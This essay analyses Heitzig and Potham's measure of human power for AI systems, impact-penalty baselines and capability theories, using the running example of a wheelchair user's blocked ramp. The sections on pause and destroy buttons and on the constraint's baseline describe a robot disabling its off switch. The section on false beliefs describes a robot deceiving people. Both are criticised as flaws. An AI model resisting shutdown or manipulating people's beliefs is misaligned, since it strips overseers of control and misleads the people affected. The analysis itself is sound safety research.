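Under the neutrality condition, I depends on how attainable a person's goals are, not on which goals they are. Adding an impossible goal must also leave I unchanged. Together with continuity and independence conditions, these require I to be based on a sum over goals. The exponent ζ comes mainly from a preference for reliability. Moving some chance of success from a less attainable goal to a more attainable one must increase power, which requires ζ to be above 1. The logarithm comes from requiring that power in two unconnected parts of life add up.

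Suppose Ben can phone someone to clear the ramp, but they come only half the time. With ζ = 2, the sum is 1 + 4 × 0.25 = 2, so he has 1 bit. With ζ = 1, he would have 1.58 bits.

Heitzig and Potham recommend ζ = 2, mainly for symmetry. Someone who can bring about any of k outcomes has log₂ k bits of power. If the same outcome happens whatever they do, they have 0 bits. If chance picks the outcome and all k are equally likely, the formula gives (1 − ζ) log₂ k, which is −log₂ k when ζ is 2. Heitzig and Potham interpret this as nature having all the power. This symmetry isn't evidence about how much people mind unreliable options.

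### Everyone together

The power of a population is

P = −log₂ Σ 2^(−ξI)

with the sum running over people. With ξ = 1, each person adds 1 divided by the number of goals they can attain, so Ben adds 1/5 when the ramp is clear and 1 when it is blocked. The sum measures disempowerment, and P rises as it falls.

| | Ramp clear | Ramp blocked | Ramp blocked, Ana's power unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ben's I | 2.32 | 0 | 0 |
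| Ana's I | 2.32 | 2.32 | Infinite |
| Sum | 0.4 | 1.2 | 1 |
| P | 1.32 | −0.26 | 0 |

Nothing the robot could do for Ana would make up for shutting Ben in, because her share of the sum can't fall below zero. This limit follows from the condition that adding an all-powerful person to the population must leave P unchanged. To get the rest of the formula, Heitzig and Potham require that everyone count alike and that P rise when power moves from a more powerful person to a less powerful one. They could replace the second requirement with the condition that some losses are too large for any gain to an equally powerful person to offset.

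P allows one person's smaller losses to be offset by another's gains. The earlier version of the proposal, in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (Heitzig and Potham, 2025), gives a rule of thumb for when people have many options and ξ = 1. Taking one option from someone requires giving at least two to a person with the same number of options, or at least five to a person with twice as many.

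Ben's protection depends on how many other people there are. Heitzig and Potham prove that no gain to k other people can justify reducing someone from 1 bit to 0, if the others also start with 1 bit each and k is at most 2^ξ − 1. With ξ = 1, this guarantee holds for only one other person. With two others, P would rise if each of them went from two attainable goals to five, even though someone had lost their last choice. If Ben had five neighbours instead of one, and blocking his ramp somehow took each of them from five goals to 26, the robot would score higher by blocking it.

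Protecting one person's last bit against gains to a million others would require a ξ of about 20. P would then depend almost entirely on whoever has the least power, much as in Rawls's principle for economic inequalities. Heitzig and Potham concede that their aversion to inequality may look extreme, but defend it by appealing to minimal individual rights. However, ξ = 1 seems too weak to secure such rights in a city.

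The measure accounts for conversion factors, since I depends on what people can do with what they have, but it doesn't guarantee that someone with a disadvantage gets more help. Heitzig and Potham show that the robot will split a resource equally between two people if both convert it into power in the same way and each extra unit adds no more than the last. But suppose each unit gives Ana 1 bit of power and Ben only half a bit. With three units to share and ξ = 1, P is highest if Ana gets 1.67 and Ben 1.33. Ben gets the larger share only if there are more than four units.

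### The future

Long-term power is

L = −log₂ E[(Σ γ_r^(u−t) · 2^(−ηP(s_u)))^ρ]

Here t is the present, the sum runs over every moment u from now on, and γ_r discounts later moments. A larger η makes the robot more averse to power that is high at some times and low at others, and a larger ρ makes it more averse to uncertainty. The conditions allow the formula to treat time in three ways and uncertainty in three ways, including some that favour fluctuation and risk. Heitzig and Potham chose the cautious ones because of the incentives they wanted the robot to have.

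Suppose γ_r is 0.9, η and ρ are 1, and the materials stay wherever the robot puts them. The discounted sum is then 0.4/0.1 = 4 for the shed and 1.2/0.1 = 12 for the ramp, so L is −2 for the shed and −3.58 for the ramp.

P doesn't record who is powerless at each moment, and L is built from P, so L can't show whether the same person always loses. If the robot shut Ben in every day, L would be the same as if it shut in Ana and Ben on alternate days. Heitzig and Potham describe an alternative that first calculates each person's power over a lifetime and then combines people. With ξ above 1, that version can favour taking turns. They prefer the original order mostly for practical reasons. For example, it gives the robot a reward at every step, which suits reinforcement learning.

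### Soft maximisation

The robot picks actions at random, with higher probabilities for actions with higher L, and a parameter β_r sets how strongly it favours them. In the ramp example, it is 3^β_r times as likely to use the shed as to block the ramp. With β_r = 5, the value in Heitzig and Potham's 2025 experiment, it would still block the ramp about once in 244 times.

They accept such mistakes because they expect the measure to miss some aspects of power, which a robot fully maximising L might ruin. In a talk abstract posted by Lummis (2025) in *GSAI Seminar October 2025*, Heitzig describes an agent that fully maximised L as "guaranteed" not to disempower humanity. The guarantee holds only relative to the agent's model of the world and this definition of power, and Heitzig gives those two limits as the reason for maximising softly.

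Randomness is a crude safeguard, however. Heitzig and Potham discuss a robot that opens boxes of switches and hands people the ones with labels they can read. If one of the switches would destroy the world, a softly maximising robot has a small chance of flipping it. They suggest that the robot plan as if it will make many mistakes later, but then act with fewer. In the same example, the robot could gain power without seeking it. More than half the switches in each box have labels that only the robot can read, and it keeps those because handing them over would take time and help nobody.

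### Menus, confirmations and commitments

A robot that maximised empowerment in the information-theoretic sense would offer people as many options as possible. One that maximises L would stop sooner if people sometimes choose badly. In the relevant proof, a person picks the option they want with a probability that rises with a rationality parameter β_h, and they are equally likely to pick each of the others by mistake. The best number of options is then about

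(e^β_h − 1)/(ζ − 1)

With ζ = 2 and β_h = 2, a person's power is highest at about six options. A person with six options picks the right one 60% of the time and has 1.09 bits of power. With 50 options, they pick the right one 13% of the time and have −0.22 bits, which is less than the 0 bits they would have with only one option.

If the robot estimated β_h at 1 instead of 2, it would offer only two options. A robot that underestimated people would therefore withhold choices from them and count this as an increase in their power. The assumption about mistakes is also unrealistic for long menus, because a person looking for one book in a library doesn't choose among all the books at once.

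For similar reasons, the robot sometimes asks people to confirm an order. Suppose someone gives the wrong answer 10% of the time, with independent errors, and any inconsistent answer restarts the process. With γ = 0.99, acting on the first order gives C = 0.89 for each goal. Asking for one confirmation raises C to 0.96, and asking for a second lowers it slightly because of the delay. The 2025 version recommended two confirmations because it did not discount the first round of questions. The calculation assumes that the robot's only objective is the person's current power. It would also overstate the benefit of asking if people clicked "yes" out of habit, because their errors would then not be independent.

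Binding commitments also help people by letting them predict what the robot will do. Suppose a person wants either task A or task B and has two buttons. If the buttons are unlabelled, the person can only guess, so C = 1/2 for each task and the person's power is −1 bit. A robot that always did A would give the person 0 bits. If it committed to doing A for one button and B for the other, a fully rational person would have 1 bit. Heitzig and Potham prove more generally that, with one fully rational person, the robot loses nothing by committing to the policy it would have followed anyway, and usually gains. At the ramp, this would favour a sign with a number to call and a binding promise to clear the way.

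The 2025 version built in this incentive by assuming that people expect the robot to take the worst action it has not ruled out. Heitzig and Potham wrote that this assumption was "not for realism". The 2026 proof assumes only that people think any such action is possible.

The robot is less accommodating when people want to give up power. In a 2025 example, it can give someone a pill that would put them in a permanent coma. For a person who can attain about 100 goals while awake, the robot provides the pill only if the chance of their taking it is below about one in a million per step. Most people would approve of this, but the robot would apply the same calculation to any other irreversible choice that reduced the person's power as much, however carefully they had considered it.

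### The experiment

The 2025 version includes one experiment, in a gridworld where a locked door stood between a simulated person and a green square. Only the robot could fetch the key. The robot wasn't given the person's goal, which was to reach the square, so it counted every open cell as a possible goal. It first learned how the person would behave for each goal, then learned its own policy. In all five training runs, it picked up the key, unlocked the door and moved out of the way.

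Moving aside is a good sign, since the assistants that Yang and colleagues tested sometimes stood in a bystander's way. But with only one person, there was no inequality for P to correct, and the robot had no incentive in this world to deceive anyone or avoid being switched off. The 2026 version leaves larger tests to later work. Its theory also assumes that the world never returns to an earlier state. The 2025 version shows that if states can recur, the equations may have several solutions, and the robot could reach different estimates of the same person's power.

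### Pausing and destroying the robot

Heitzig and Potham also consider a robot with a pause button and a destroy button, where the robot can disable either or both. A person has power y while the robot is helping and x while it isn't. At each step, if the buttons work, the person pauses the robot with probability p and destroys it with probability q. Each working button gives the person an extra choice, but they lose the robot's help temporarily if they pause it and permanently if they destroy it.

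In their numerical example, y is 100, x is 90 and γ_r is 0.99. The robot leaves the pause button working if p is below about 1/11, and disables the destroy button unless q is very small. The proof treats 100 and 90 as numbers of attainable goals, however, although the proposition is about power in bits. If d is the number of bits that the robot's help adds, and ξ, η and ρ are 1, the formula for L makes a working pause button better than no buttons when

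γ_r · p · (2^d − 1) < 1

A robot that doubles the number of goals a person can attain (d = 1) therefore always allows pausing. If its help is worth 10 bits (d = 10), it disables the pause button once p exceeds about one in a thousand, so the more people depend on the robot, the harder it is for them to stop it. The result for the destroy button is similar to the published one. With d = 1 and p = 0.01, the robot disables the destroy button when q is above roughly 0.0017.

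This falls short of the usual standard, which is that a safe agent should neither block nor trigger its shutdown mechanism, and should otherwise pursue its objectives effectively (*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, 2025). The same difficulty arises with objectives that don't measure power. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) restates a theorem by Elliott Thornley that, under certain conditions, an agent that prefers the outcome in which its off button isn't pressed will reliably prevent anyone from pressing it. The agent may have good reasons for this preference, such as expecting to do more good if it keeps running. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) shows that even an AI with exactly the same payoffs as a rational human may avoid shutdown if each of them sees only part of the situation.

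Heitzig and Potham reply that the robot resists only when resisting increases human power as measured by L, so it is unclear whether the resistance is undesirable. This reply is weak because people most need an off switch when the robot's measure or its model of the world is wrong, and Heitzig and Potham themselves expect the measure to be incomplete.

Heitzig and Potham give a better answer in an appendix, where they suggest making the robot assume that it might break down or become corrupted and start minimising human power. This assumption would give the robot a reason to keep people independent of it, and probably to leave them a way to destroy it. Heitzig and Potham did not repeat the button calculation with this assumption.

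### False beliefs and borrowed power

L can also reward deception. In an example from 2025, two people each choose whether to cooperate. If both cooperate, each attains their goal with probability 3/4. If only one does, that person's probability is 1/3 and the other's is 1. If neither does, each has a probability of 1/6. Someone who expects the other to refuse therefore does best by cooperating, so if the robot makes each falsely expect the other to refuse, both cooperate. With ζ = 2 and ξ = 1, the sum in P is 10 when their beliefs are accurate and only one cooperates, but 3.6 when the robot deceives them and both cooperate.

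Heitzig and Potham suggest that the better result might justify the manipulation, but they propose penalising the robot for any gap between what people believe about each other and what it predicts they will do. The penalty seems necessary because people can't judge for themselves whether to trust one another if the robot deceives them whenever this improves their chances.

A related weakness is that C counts options that Ben has only while the robot cooperates. If the robot blocked the ramp but moved the materials whenever Ben asked, C would be close to 1 for all five places, but the philosopher Philip Pettit would not call Ben free. *Some Reflections on Capability and Republican Freedom* explains that, in Pettit's republican view, a wife whose husband lets her do as she likes is unfree, because she can do so only by the luck of having such a husband. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy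 covers John Alexander's version of the capability approach, which is built on freedom from domination. Binding commitments and planning for a corrupted robot would both reduce Ben's dependence on the robot's goodwill.

### Neutral goals or a list

Because neutrality makes all goals count equally, the measure, like empowerment, doesn't distinguish the clinic from the park. It would even increase if Ben lost the clinic and gained two cafés.

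The result also depends on which goals the robot counts as separate, because dividing a place into several goals gives it more weight, even if nobody intends it. If the robot counted ten sections of the library as separate goals, Ben would have 14 goals. Losing the library would then cost him 1.81 bits, and losing the clinic only 0.11. If the robot instead counted each place once but gave the clinic ten times the weight of each other place, the two losses would be swapped.

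Dividing goals too finely causes more trouble once P combines people's power. Suppose the robot's model includes 1,000 arrangements of toy bricks that Ben can make wherever he is, but no such hobby for Ana. Ben's individual loss from the blocked ramp is still 2.32 bits, because the bricks multiply his goals by the same number before and after. But they also make him look extremely powerful, so P falls by only about 0.006 instead of 1.58, and he loses nearly all his protection.

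Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that the choice of goals can distort the measure. They suggest several remedies, including making every state a possible goal. This avoids a separate list of goals but makes power depend on how finely the model describes the world, as reachability does. They also suggest using language models to generate typical human goals, without collecting data about particular people, or weighting goals by how likely people are to have them. This weighting would help with the bricks, but it could undervalue a clinic that people need rarely but urgently.

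They reject London and Heidari's approach partly because a list of fundamental capabilities is hard to compile and an AI would need a deep understanding of meaning to apply it. The objection is fair, but their own robot needs a model of what each person would do to pursue each goal. They worry about "wishful thinking", in which an inaccurate model happens to be convenient for the robot.

A list that included medical care would protect Ben's access to the clinic no matter how many cafés he gained. The neutral measure would count losses that the list's writers forgot, but might give them little weight. Designers could use the list for minimums that the robot may not breach and the measure for everything else.

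### Power as a constraint

Maximising L is far from low impact. A robot that did it would look for doors to unlock everywhere, and it would want to keep running so that it could continue. Heitzig and Potham also mention using L as a constraint on a robot with some other aim. In one version, an action is permissible if

E[2^(−L(s′))] ≤ 2^(−ηP(s)) / (1 − γ_r)

The left side is the disempowerment the robot expects from the next state on, and the right side is what that disempowerment would be if power stayed at its present level forever. With the earlier numbers, the limit is 4. The shed gives exactly 4 and the ramp gives 12, so the robot uses the shed and collects a task reward of 0.9. As with the capability constraint, the designers don't have to set a β.

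The constraint applies to everyone's power combined, so gains can still offset losses. The robot could block the ramp for one step if it then gave Ana and Ben seven places to go instead of five, since 1.2 + 0.9 × 2.86 is about 3.8. It could also shut Ben in permanently if his neighbours gained enough power in total. Designers could prevent this by applying the constraint to each person's power separately, but that would bring back the problem of the crowded street.

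The constraint's baseline is also a problem because it is people's present power. If shops were about to close for reasons unrelated to the robot, the robot might have no permissible action. It might even have to disable its own off switch, because people's present power includes the robot's help, and they would have less power if somebody turned it off. If the designers instead compared each action with doing nothing, leaving the switch alone would always be permissible.

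## What to preserve when the starting point is unjust

The penalties and constraints that protected Ben worked because he had a ramp to lose. Suppose his building never had a ramp, only three steps from the front door to the street, so Ana comes and goes while Ben stays at home. A robot that does nothing there has a deviation of zero, whichever target and baseline its designers pick.

Building a ramp may even reduce the robot's reward. With Ben's usual mix of days, a penalty on both gains and losses would subtract 0.4β for building one, as much as for blocking an existing ramp. A penalty on losses alone would neither subtract nor add anything, so the robot would not give up even 0.01 of its task reward to let Ben out.

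People with many options also have the most to lose, so a penalty on lost options makes a robot most careful around them.

### Baselines as moral claims

Researchers have compared baselines mainly by how agents behave in gridworlds. But the choice of baseline is also a moral one, because it determines which losses count against an AI. The table shows when a robot would lose reward under each baseline. It counts only losses in Ana's and Ben's options and treats each day as one step.

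| What happens | Starting state | Inaction | Stepwise inaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody ever built a ramp | Never | Never | Never |
| The landlord removes the ramp while the robot is at work | Every day afterwards | Never | Never |
| The council builds a ramp on Ana's parking space | Every day afterwards, for Ana's loss | Never | Never |
| The robot blocks the ramp and leaves it blocked | Every day | Every day | On the first day |
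| The robot removes the ramp a day before the landlord would have | Every day | On the first day | On the first day |

The starting-state baseline measures the robot's effects against whatever people have when someone switches it on, and that date is arbitrary. If the landlord removed the ramp on Monday, a robot that started on Sunday has a reason to put it back and one that started on Tuesday has none, although Ben's claim to a way out is the same. The robot also has a reason to stop the council from building a ramp, because the baseline counts Ana's loss but not Ben's gain. Amodei and colleagues treated the existing state of a place as a rough guide to what people want. At best, it shows what the people who arranged the place wanted, and the people who put steps at every door on a street could probably climb them.

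The inaction baseline is fairer because it gives the robot no reason to obstruct the council. Its moral weakness is that it excuses harm that would have happened anyway. A robot that demolishes the ramp a day early is penalized for only one day of Ben's confinement. The problem is worse with several robots. Suppose two robots put loads on the ramp at the same time, and either load is enough to block it. Each robot compares its action with a world in which it did nothing and the other robot still blocked the ramp, so neither loses any reward even though Ben can't get out.

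With stepwise inaction, a ramp that the robot has blocked becomes part of the baseline, like the open front door in Krakovna and colleagues' example, so the robot has no reason to clear it. Most people would say that someone who wrongly shuts a neighbour in has a continuing duty to let them out. The plain inaction baseline preserves that duty, but only while the same robot is at work. If the company replaces it, the new robot's baseline begins with the ramp already blocked.

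To take account of a ramp that should have been there all along, designers would have to compare Ben's situation with what he is entitled to. For example, if everyone is entitled to at least θ places to go and person i has qᵢ, they could use

d = (1/n) · Σᵢ max(θ − qᵢ, 0)

With θ = 5 and only his home open to him, Ben adds 4 to the sum, so d is 2 until someone builds a ramp. The robot would then have a reason to build one, whatever its task. The impact penalty has become a second task, and somebody has to decide what people are entitled to and who should give way.

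### People already below the minimum

London and Heidari come close to this idea without adopting it. They call conditions that force a person below a minimum "a moral shortcoming to be rectified". But their minimum condition protects only people who still have an acceptable life, and Ben doesn't have one if he needs the clinic and can't leave his building. They add in a footnote that, for people in his position, the interaction should at least not further impede access to basic capabilities.

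Suppose a friend visits Ben every day, and the robot blocks the gate so that the friend can't get in. The footnote covers Ben's loss of company, but the minimum condition doesn't, because he was already below the minimum for health. To apply the footnote, a designer has to compare levels of each capability, because checking whether Ben still has an acceptable life wouldn't reveal the loss.

London and Heidari give no separate argument for asking so little. The most likely explanation is that they distinguish permissible conduct from assistance. Any interaction must meet the minimum condition to be permissible, whereas raising someone above a minimum is, in their view, meritorious and among the most significant benefits an AI system can provide. On this reading, Ben has a claim on society as a whole, but a delivery company that leaves him where he was hasn't wronged him, even if somebody else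 has. That seems a reasonable way to divide responsibility, provided that somebody does act on his claim.

Their life-plan condition makes things harder for Ben. It protects the best plans a person had before the interaction, so it effectively uses a starting-state baseline. Read literally, it permits leaving Ben indoors, because his best available plan is a day at home and almost any action leaves that intact. It also forbids building a ramp on Ana's parking space if her best plans depend on it, unless she gets something as good in return.

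London and Heidari would probably reject that result. They describe the underlying claim as the freedom to pursue any reasonable life plan that doesn't impinge on other people's basic entitlements, and they want to prioritize people whom society has historically underserved. But the formula contains neither qualification, so a designer would have to add both.

### Rules for sharing out options

Suppose a housing association uses an AI to plan a new entrance to the building. The only free ground is Ana's parking space. The more of it a plan uses, the farther away she has to park and the fewer places she can reach in a day. A side door needs the least ground, but a caretaker would have to unlock it for Ben each time. A short ramp at the front would be steep. A long one would be gentle enough for Ben to reach one more place before he tires. The table gives the number of places open to each of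 them in a day, including home:

| Plan | Ana | Ben | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 20 | 1 | 21 |
| Side door | 15 | 5 | 20 |
| Short ramp | 12 | 6 | 18 |
| Long ramp | 8 | 7 | 15 |

Different rules favour different plans:

| Rule | Favoured plan |
|---|---|
| Make nobody worse off | No change |
| Make the total as large as possible | No change |
| Give everyone at least five places | Side door, short ramp or long ramp |
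| Give mild priority to the worse off | Side door |
| Give stronger priority to the worse off | Short ramp |
| Give the worst-off person as much as possible | Long ramp |
| Let everyone stand as an equal | Short ramp or long ramp |

Every rule that gives special weight to Ben's situation favours some change. These rules differ on how much Ana should give up and on the side door.

The minimum of five places represents Nussbaum's threshold. Nussbaum (2011), in *Creating Capabilities*, holds that people who need more help to reach the threshold should get more, but makes no general commitment about inequalities above it. The threshold therefore gives no basis for choosing between three plans that all give Ben five places or more. There are exceptions, such as voting, because giving women half as many votes as men would be disrespectful even if half were ample.

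If the minimum were ten places, no plan would bring Ben up to it, and an AI that only counted the people above the minimum would have no reason to help him. But Nussbaum would move people closer to the minimum straight away, even when they can't yet reach it.

The rules about priority come from a debate over whether to give one person a larger benefit or someone worse off a smaller one. The philosopher Derek Parfit discusses an example in which Thomas Nagel must choose between giving one child a greater benefit and helping the other child, who is worse off. Utilitarians would always aim for the greatest sum of benefits. Parfit distinguishes two reasons for accepting a smaller sum, either to make people more equal or to give priority to those who are worse off. An AI that tried only to narrow the gap between Ana and Ben could succeed by shutting Ana in as well, but doing so would not serve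 the goal of an AI that gave priority to the worse off.

The AI has to decide how much priority to give Ben, and that choice changes which option comes first. Adding up the base-2 logarithms of the two numbers favours Ben mildly and puts the side door first with 6.23, just ahead of the short ramp with 6.17. The AI could instead add up 1 divided by each number and make the result as small as possible, as Heitzig and Potham's measure does with ξ = 1. The short ramp then comes first with 0.250, against 0.267 for the side door and 0.268 for the long ramp. Cubing each fraction before adding puts the long ramp first.

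As the weight increases further, the result approaches a simplified version of Rawls's difference principle that depends only on how well off the worst-off person is. The actual principle applies to whole societies. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Argument for the Difference Principle and the Four Stage Sequence*, it requires a society to choose the economic system that makes the least advantaged class better off than any other feasible system would, while maintaining equal basic liberties and fair equality of opportunity. It covers inequalities in income, wealth, powers and positions of responsibility.

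The long ramp takes four more places from Ana than the short ramp does and gives Ben only one more, which illustrates a common objection to the principle. The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson argues that giving the worst off absolute priority might demand considerable sacrifices from people only slightly better off, for trifling gains. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes her alternative, democratic equality, as a capability theory based on equal democratic citizenship. It is a form of what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls relational equality, as opposed to equal shares of some good. On this view, people need enough to vote, work and use public places as equals, without living at anyone's mercy. Once they have that, remaining inequalities are much less troubling.

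Under democratic equality, the side door fails because Ben would need a caretaker's cooperation every time he left home. The short front ramp is enough if the seventh place is an amusement park, but he needs the long one if it is the polling station. Nussbaum's full list would probably exclude the side door too, because the list includes being treated as a person of equal worth, which a count of places leaves out.

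### Options that deserve no protection

Counting places also assumes that every option is worth keeping. Nussbaum (2003), in *Capabilities as Fundamental Entitlements*, doubts that promoting freedom in general is a coherent aim, because some freedoms limit others. A company's freedom to pollute, for example, limits other people's freedom to enjoy a clean environment. Sen replied in a public discussion that freedom is always good in itself but can be badly used, like male strength, which some men use to beat women. Nussbaum answers that some freedoms are unjust by definition, such as an employer's freedom to discriminate by race. Other freedoms, such as riding a motorcycle without a helmet, are merely unimportant.

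The amount people would pay for a freedom is a poor guide to its importance. Nussbaum points out that motorcyclists might pay a lot to ride without a helmet, while many citizens would pay little for the right to vote. An AI that learned from such figures how much weight to give each freedom could protect riding without a helmet more carefully than voting.

Power over other people raises the most serious problem for an impact penalty. Suppose Ben's landlord can lock him in from outside, and a robot is asked to fit a new front-door lock that residents can always open. The landlord would lose an option, so a neutral penalty discourages the robot from doing the job. Counting Ben's gain wouldn't necessarily help. If the robot predicts that the landlord will never use the old lock, it will conclude that Ben can already come and go, and that the new lock gives him no new options.

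Jonathan Wolff and Avner de-Shalit address this with the idea of capability security, which is whether people can count on having a capability in the future. Nussbaum applies the idea to Vasanti, a woman in Gujarat who had left an abusive husband and depended on a loan from her brothers. The loan gave her real opportunities, but her brothers could demand repayment or make her leave the house at any time. Like the new lock in Ben's case, a later loan from an organisation called SEWA made her opportunities secure, because she could keep up the payments as long as she worked regularly.

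Designers still have to model harmful powers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a dispute over whether "capability" should cover only valuable opportunities. Critics of that restriction note that researchers studying domestic violence have to consider whether husbands are able to commit it. Similarly, a robot's model has to include the landlord's power to lock Ben in, or the robot can't tell that Ben's way out is insecure. But the robot should not lose reward when the landlord loses this power.

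Letting the robot decide which powers are harmful would be risky, since one mistake could lead it to disregard options that people are entitled to. A published list of powers it need not preserve would be safer. The law could supply most of the entries, but not all. Nussbaum noted in 2003, for example, that many societies still had no law against marital rape.

### When every choice wrongs someone

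Even a good list of minimums can leave an AI with no acceptable action. Suppose Ben's building has a ramp again, and a robot's load is blocking the gate when an ambulance needs to get through. The robot can move the load only onto Ben's ramp, which he needs to get to a clinic appointment, or onto the ramp next door, which a neighbour needs to get to dialysis. Leaving the load at the gate would endanger the patient waiting for the ambulance. A strict constraint against taking anyone below a minimum rules out all three choices. Without a fallback rule, the robot would stand still and keep the ambulance out.

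Nussbaum (2000), in *The Costs of Tragedy*, separates the obvious question in such cases, what to do, from the tragic question of whether any alternative is free from serious moral wrongdoing. A weighted penalty can settle the obvious question, probably in favor of sending the load to Ben's ramp if he can postpone his appointment. It can't settle the tragic one, because its result doesn't distinguish a wrong done to Ben from a large inconvenience. In Nussbaum's view, violating a basic entitlement is a distinctive kind of cost that nobody would have to bear in a fully just society.

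Sen has argued that people can't rank the alternatives in tragic cases, but Nussbaum thinks they sometimes can. In a play by Aeschylus, Eteocles chooses to kill his brother because the alternative, the destruction of the whole city, is clearly worse. Killing his brother is still a horrible wrong. If Nussbaum is right, a robot could take the best available action and also record that it has wronged someone. It could then tell Ben and the person in charge, and clear Ben's ramp before doing anything else.

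Asking the tragic question also helps people prevent the next conflict. Poor parents in Gujarat may feel they have to keep their children out of school because the family needs the children's wages. Nussbaum reports that the Indian state of Kerala responded to this dilemma with flexible school hours and a midday meal worth more than the lost wages. The programme almost eliminated illiteracy there, and India's Supreme Court later required such meals in all government schools. At the gate, the equivalent might be a marked space for loads. The robot couldn't produce that solution at any value of β, because marking a space isn't among its available actions.

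Some conflicts come from badly chosen thresholds. Nussbaum warns that if a threshold is too high for any nation to meet, tragic conflicts will be everywhere and no amount of ingenuity will resolve them. If it is too low, people can meet it and still lack what human dignity requires. When resources are too scarce to bring everyone up to a sensible threshold, Nussbaum would give some priority to capabilities that open up others, as access to credit did for Vasanti. Being able to leave home is probably one of these capabilities.

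### The case for only avoiding harm

A duty only to avoid making anyone worse off doesn't help Ben if he never had a ramp. The best argument for limiting an AI to this duty is that it usually has no authority to do more. If a contractor's robot dug up Ana's parking space to build Ben a ramp, it might be right about what justice requires, but nobody authorized it to decide. A council could hear from both of them first, compensate Ana, and answer to voters and courts afterwards.

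The philosophers whose rules would help Ben mostly have such institutions in mind. Rawls presents the principles of justice as the basis for a society's "foundation charter". Nussbaum leaves each nation to set its own thresholds through its constitution, legislature and courts. In *Capabilities as Fundamental Entitlements*, Nussbaum separates justifying a list of capabilities from enforcing it. A good case for the ten capabilities can help persuade other countries, but it justifies intervention only in response to very grave crimes, because a state's sovereignty rests on its people's consent. The comparison with robots is loose, but a company's designers can hardly claim that passers-by have consented to their view of justice.

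An AI that redistributes options has to judge what people have, need and deserve. A mistake by a widely used AI could affect people in thousands of towns at once, whereas a council's mistake affects one town. General permission to take options from advantaged people would also give an AI a reason to acquire the power to do so. An AI needs less knowledge to fulfil a duty not to make things worse, and people can more easily check whether it has done so.

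This defence assumes that the institutions work. If few wheelchair users can get into the council's meetings, justice is left to people who may never hear from Ben. However, that is a better reason for an AI to help Ben write to the council than to overrule the council.

The defence also supports a narrower penalty than current ones. It gives an AI a reason not to take options from Ana, but it doesn't justify penalising the AI when Ben gains options, and it gives the AI no reason to obstruct the council or ignore harm it caused earlier. A penalty on each person's losses, measured against the plain inaction baseline, fits the argument best, although designers would still have to deal with harm that two robots cause together.

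In some tasks, an AI can't leave things as they are. If the front steps crumble and a robot has to rebuild the entrance, new steps and a ramp may cost the same and suit Ana equally well. A duty not to make anyone worse off permits either choice, yet new steps could keep Ben stuck at home for decades. Designers could have the robot break such ties in favour of the person with fewer options. Since this would take nothing from Ana, the objection about mandates hardly applies.

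## When AI use changes people's skills and wishes

The examples so far changed Ben's surroundings but not his abilities or wishes. But if the ramp is blocked for a year, he may stop wanting to go out. If an assistant plans all his journeys, he may forget how to find a step-free route. Either change can hide a loss from an AI meant to avoid causing such losses.

### Learning not to want

In La Fontaine's fable, a starving fox can't reach some ripe grapes and declares them too green to eat. In *Sour grapes*, first published in 1983, Elster (2016) calls such wishes adaptive preferences, meaning preferences that people have unknowingly adjusted to what they can get. He uses them to argue against utilitarians who judge a society by how well it satisfies people's wants. By that measure, the fox loses nothing when he is kept from the grapes, since he thinks they are sour, even though he thinks so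 only because he can't have them.

The same thing can happen to an impact penalty that values Ben's options by his own tastes. At first, he wants to stay in on two days out of ten, so blocking the ramp gives a deviation of 0.4, and the robot uses the shed if β is above 0.25. Suppose that after a year he wants to stay in on nine days out of ten. The deviation is then 0.05, and the robot uses the shed only if β is above 2. With β at 1, the penalty protects Ben in the first week but not after a year.

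London and Heidari's life-plan condition has the same weakness, because it protects whatever plans a person currently values most. LibreTexts' *The capability approach and adaptive preferences* notes that the capability approach sometimes amounts to treating well-being as getting what one desires, in which case adaptation can distort it too. A plain count of options, a list of minimums or Heitzig and Potham's neutral goals would still reflect Ben's full loss.

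Sen argues that the distortion is worst for people who have the least. They may not dare to want what better-off people confidently want, so the strength of a person's desire partly reflects how well off they are. Sen still accepts desires as useful evidence of what people value, but not as a complete measure.

Sen's best-known evidence is a 1944 survey near Calcutta, the year after the Great Bengal Famine. Nearly half of the widowers described their health as ill or indifferent, compared with 2.5% of the widows, although the widows tended to be worse nourished. (The figure for widowers is 48.5% in *What are Adaptive Preferences?*, a 2015 paper discussed below, and 45.6% in Pomona College course notes that quote Nussbaum.) A health service that set its priorities by these answers would have treated the men first.

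Adjusting one's wishes to what is possible is not always a problem. A child who gives up wanting to fly like a bird avoids a lifetime of frustration. Elster distinguishes good adjustments from bad ones by how they come about, so a fox that deliberately cultivated a taste for lower-hanging fruit would not have an adaptive preference. Nussbaum thinks we also need a view of what people are entitled to. She gives the example of videos that SEWA made to show women in India what they could do. If the videos had taught the women to hide at home all day, nobody would say they had corrected the women's preferences, however well informed the women felt afterwards.

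### The charge of disrespect

In *Adaptive preferences and women's options*, Nussbaum (2001) acknowledges that her list of capabilities goes against many preferences women have had about their own lives. Her main defence is that governments should secure each capability and leave people to decide whether to use it.

Terlazzo (2014), in *The Perfectionism of Nussbaum's Adaptive Preferences*, accepts that this rules out coercion, but argues that people are owed a second kind of respect, because a government can leave someone free to live as they choose and still treat their idea of a good life as a mistake. The philosopher Elizabeth Barnes makes a related objection about disability. If a good life requires every capability on the list, and a disabled person lacks one, the theory seems to imply that their satisfaction with life is merely a coping mechanism.

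*What are Adaptive Preferences?* (2015) replies that critics have confused the judgement that a preference is irrational and a bad guide to the person's own interests with the judgement that it is a bad guide to what people are entitled to. A widow who gives her food to her children may be rational, because she cares more about them than about herself or because they will look after her later. Her choice still gives a government no reason to provide less health care for widows.

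The paper proposes a test for the second judgement. If someone rejects a capability they have never had, their rejection shouldn't count as evidence that it is unimportant. So the view that money doesn't matter is reliable from a monk who chose poverty when he had other options, but not from a woman who never had any money of her own. On this account, most disabled people's satisfaction with their lives is reliable too. Blind and deaf people use their senses in different ways, and they are deprived of capabilities mostly by how others have arranged society.

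The reply seems right for an impact penalty, which only has to limit what an AI may take away. If Ben says he is happy at home, the robot can believe him and still keep the ramp clear. Pushing him out of the door would be disrespectful. Institutions that go further and try to change what people want still show some disrespect. According to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment*, the philosopher Serene Khader would allow such intervention, but in a deliberative form that aims at people's own deeply held desires for a flourishing life.

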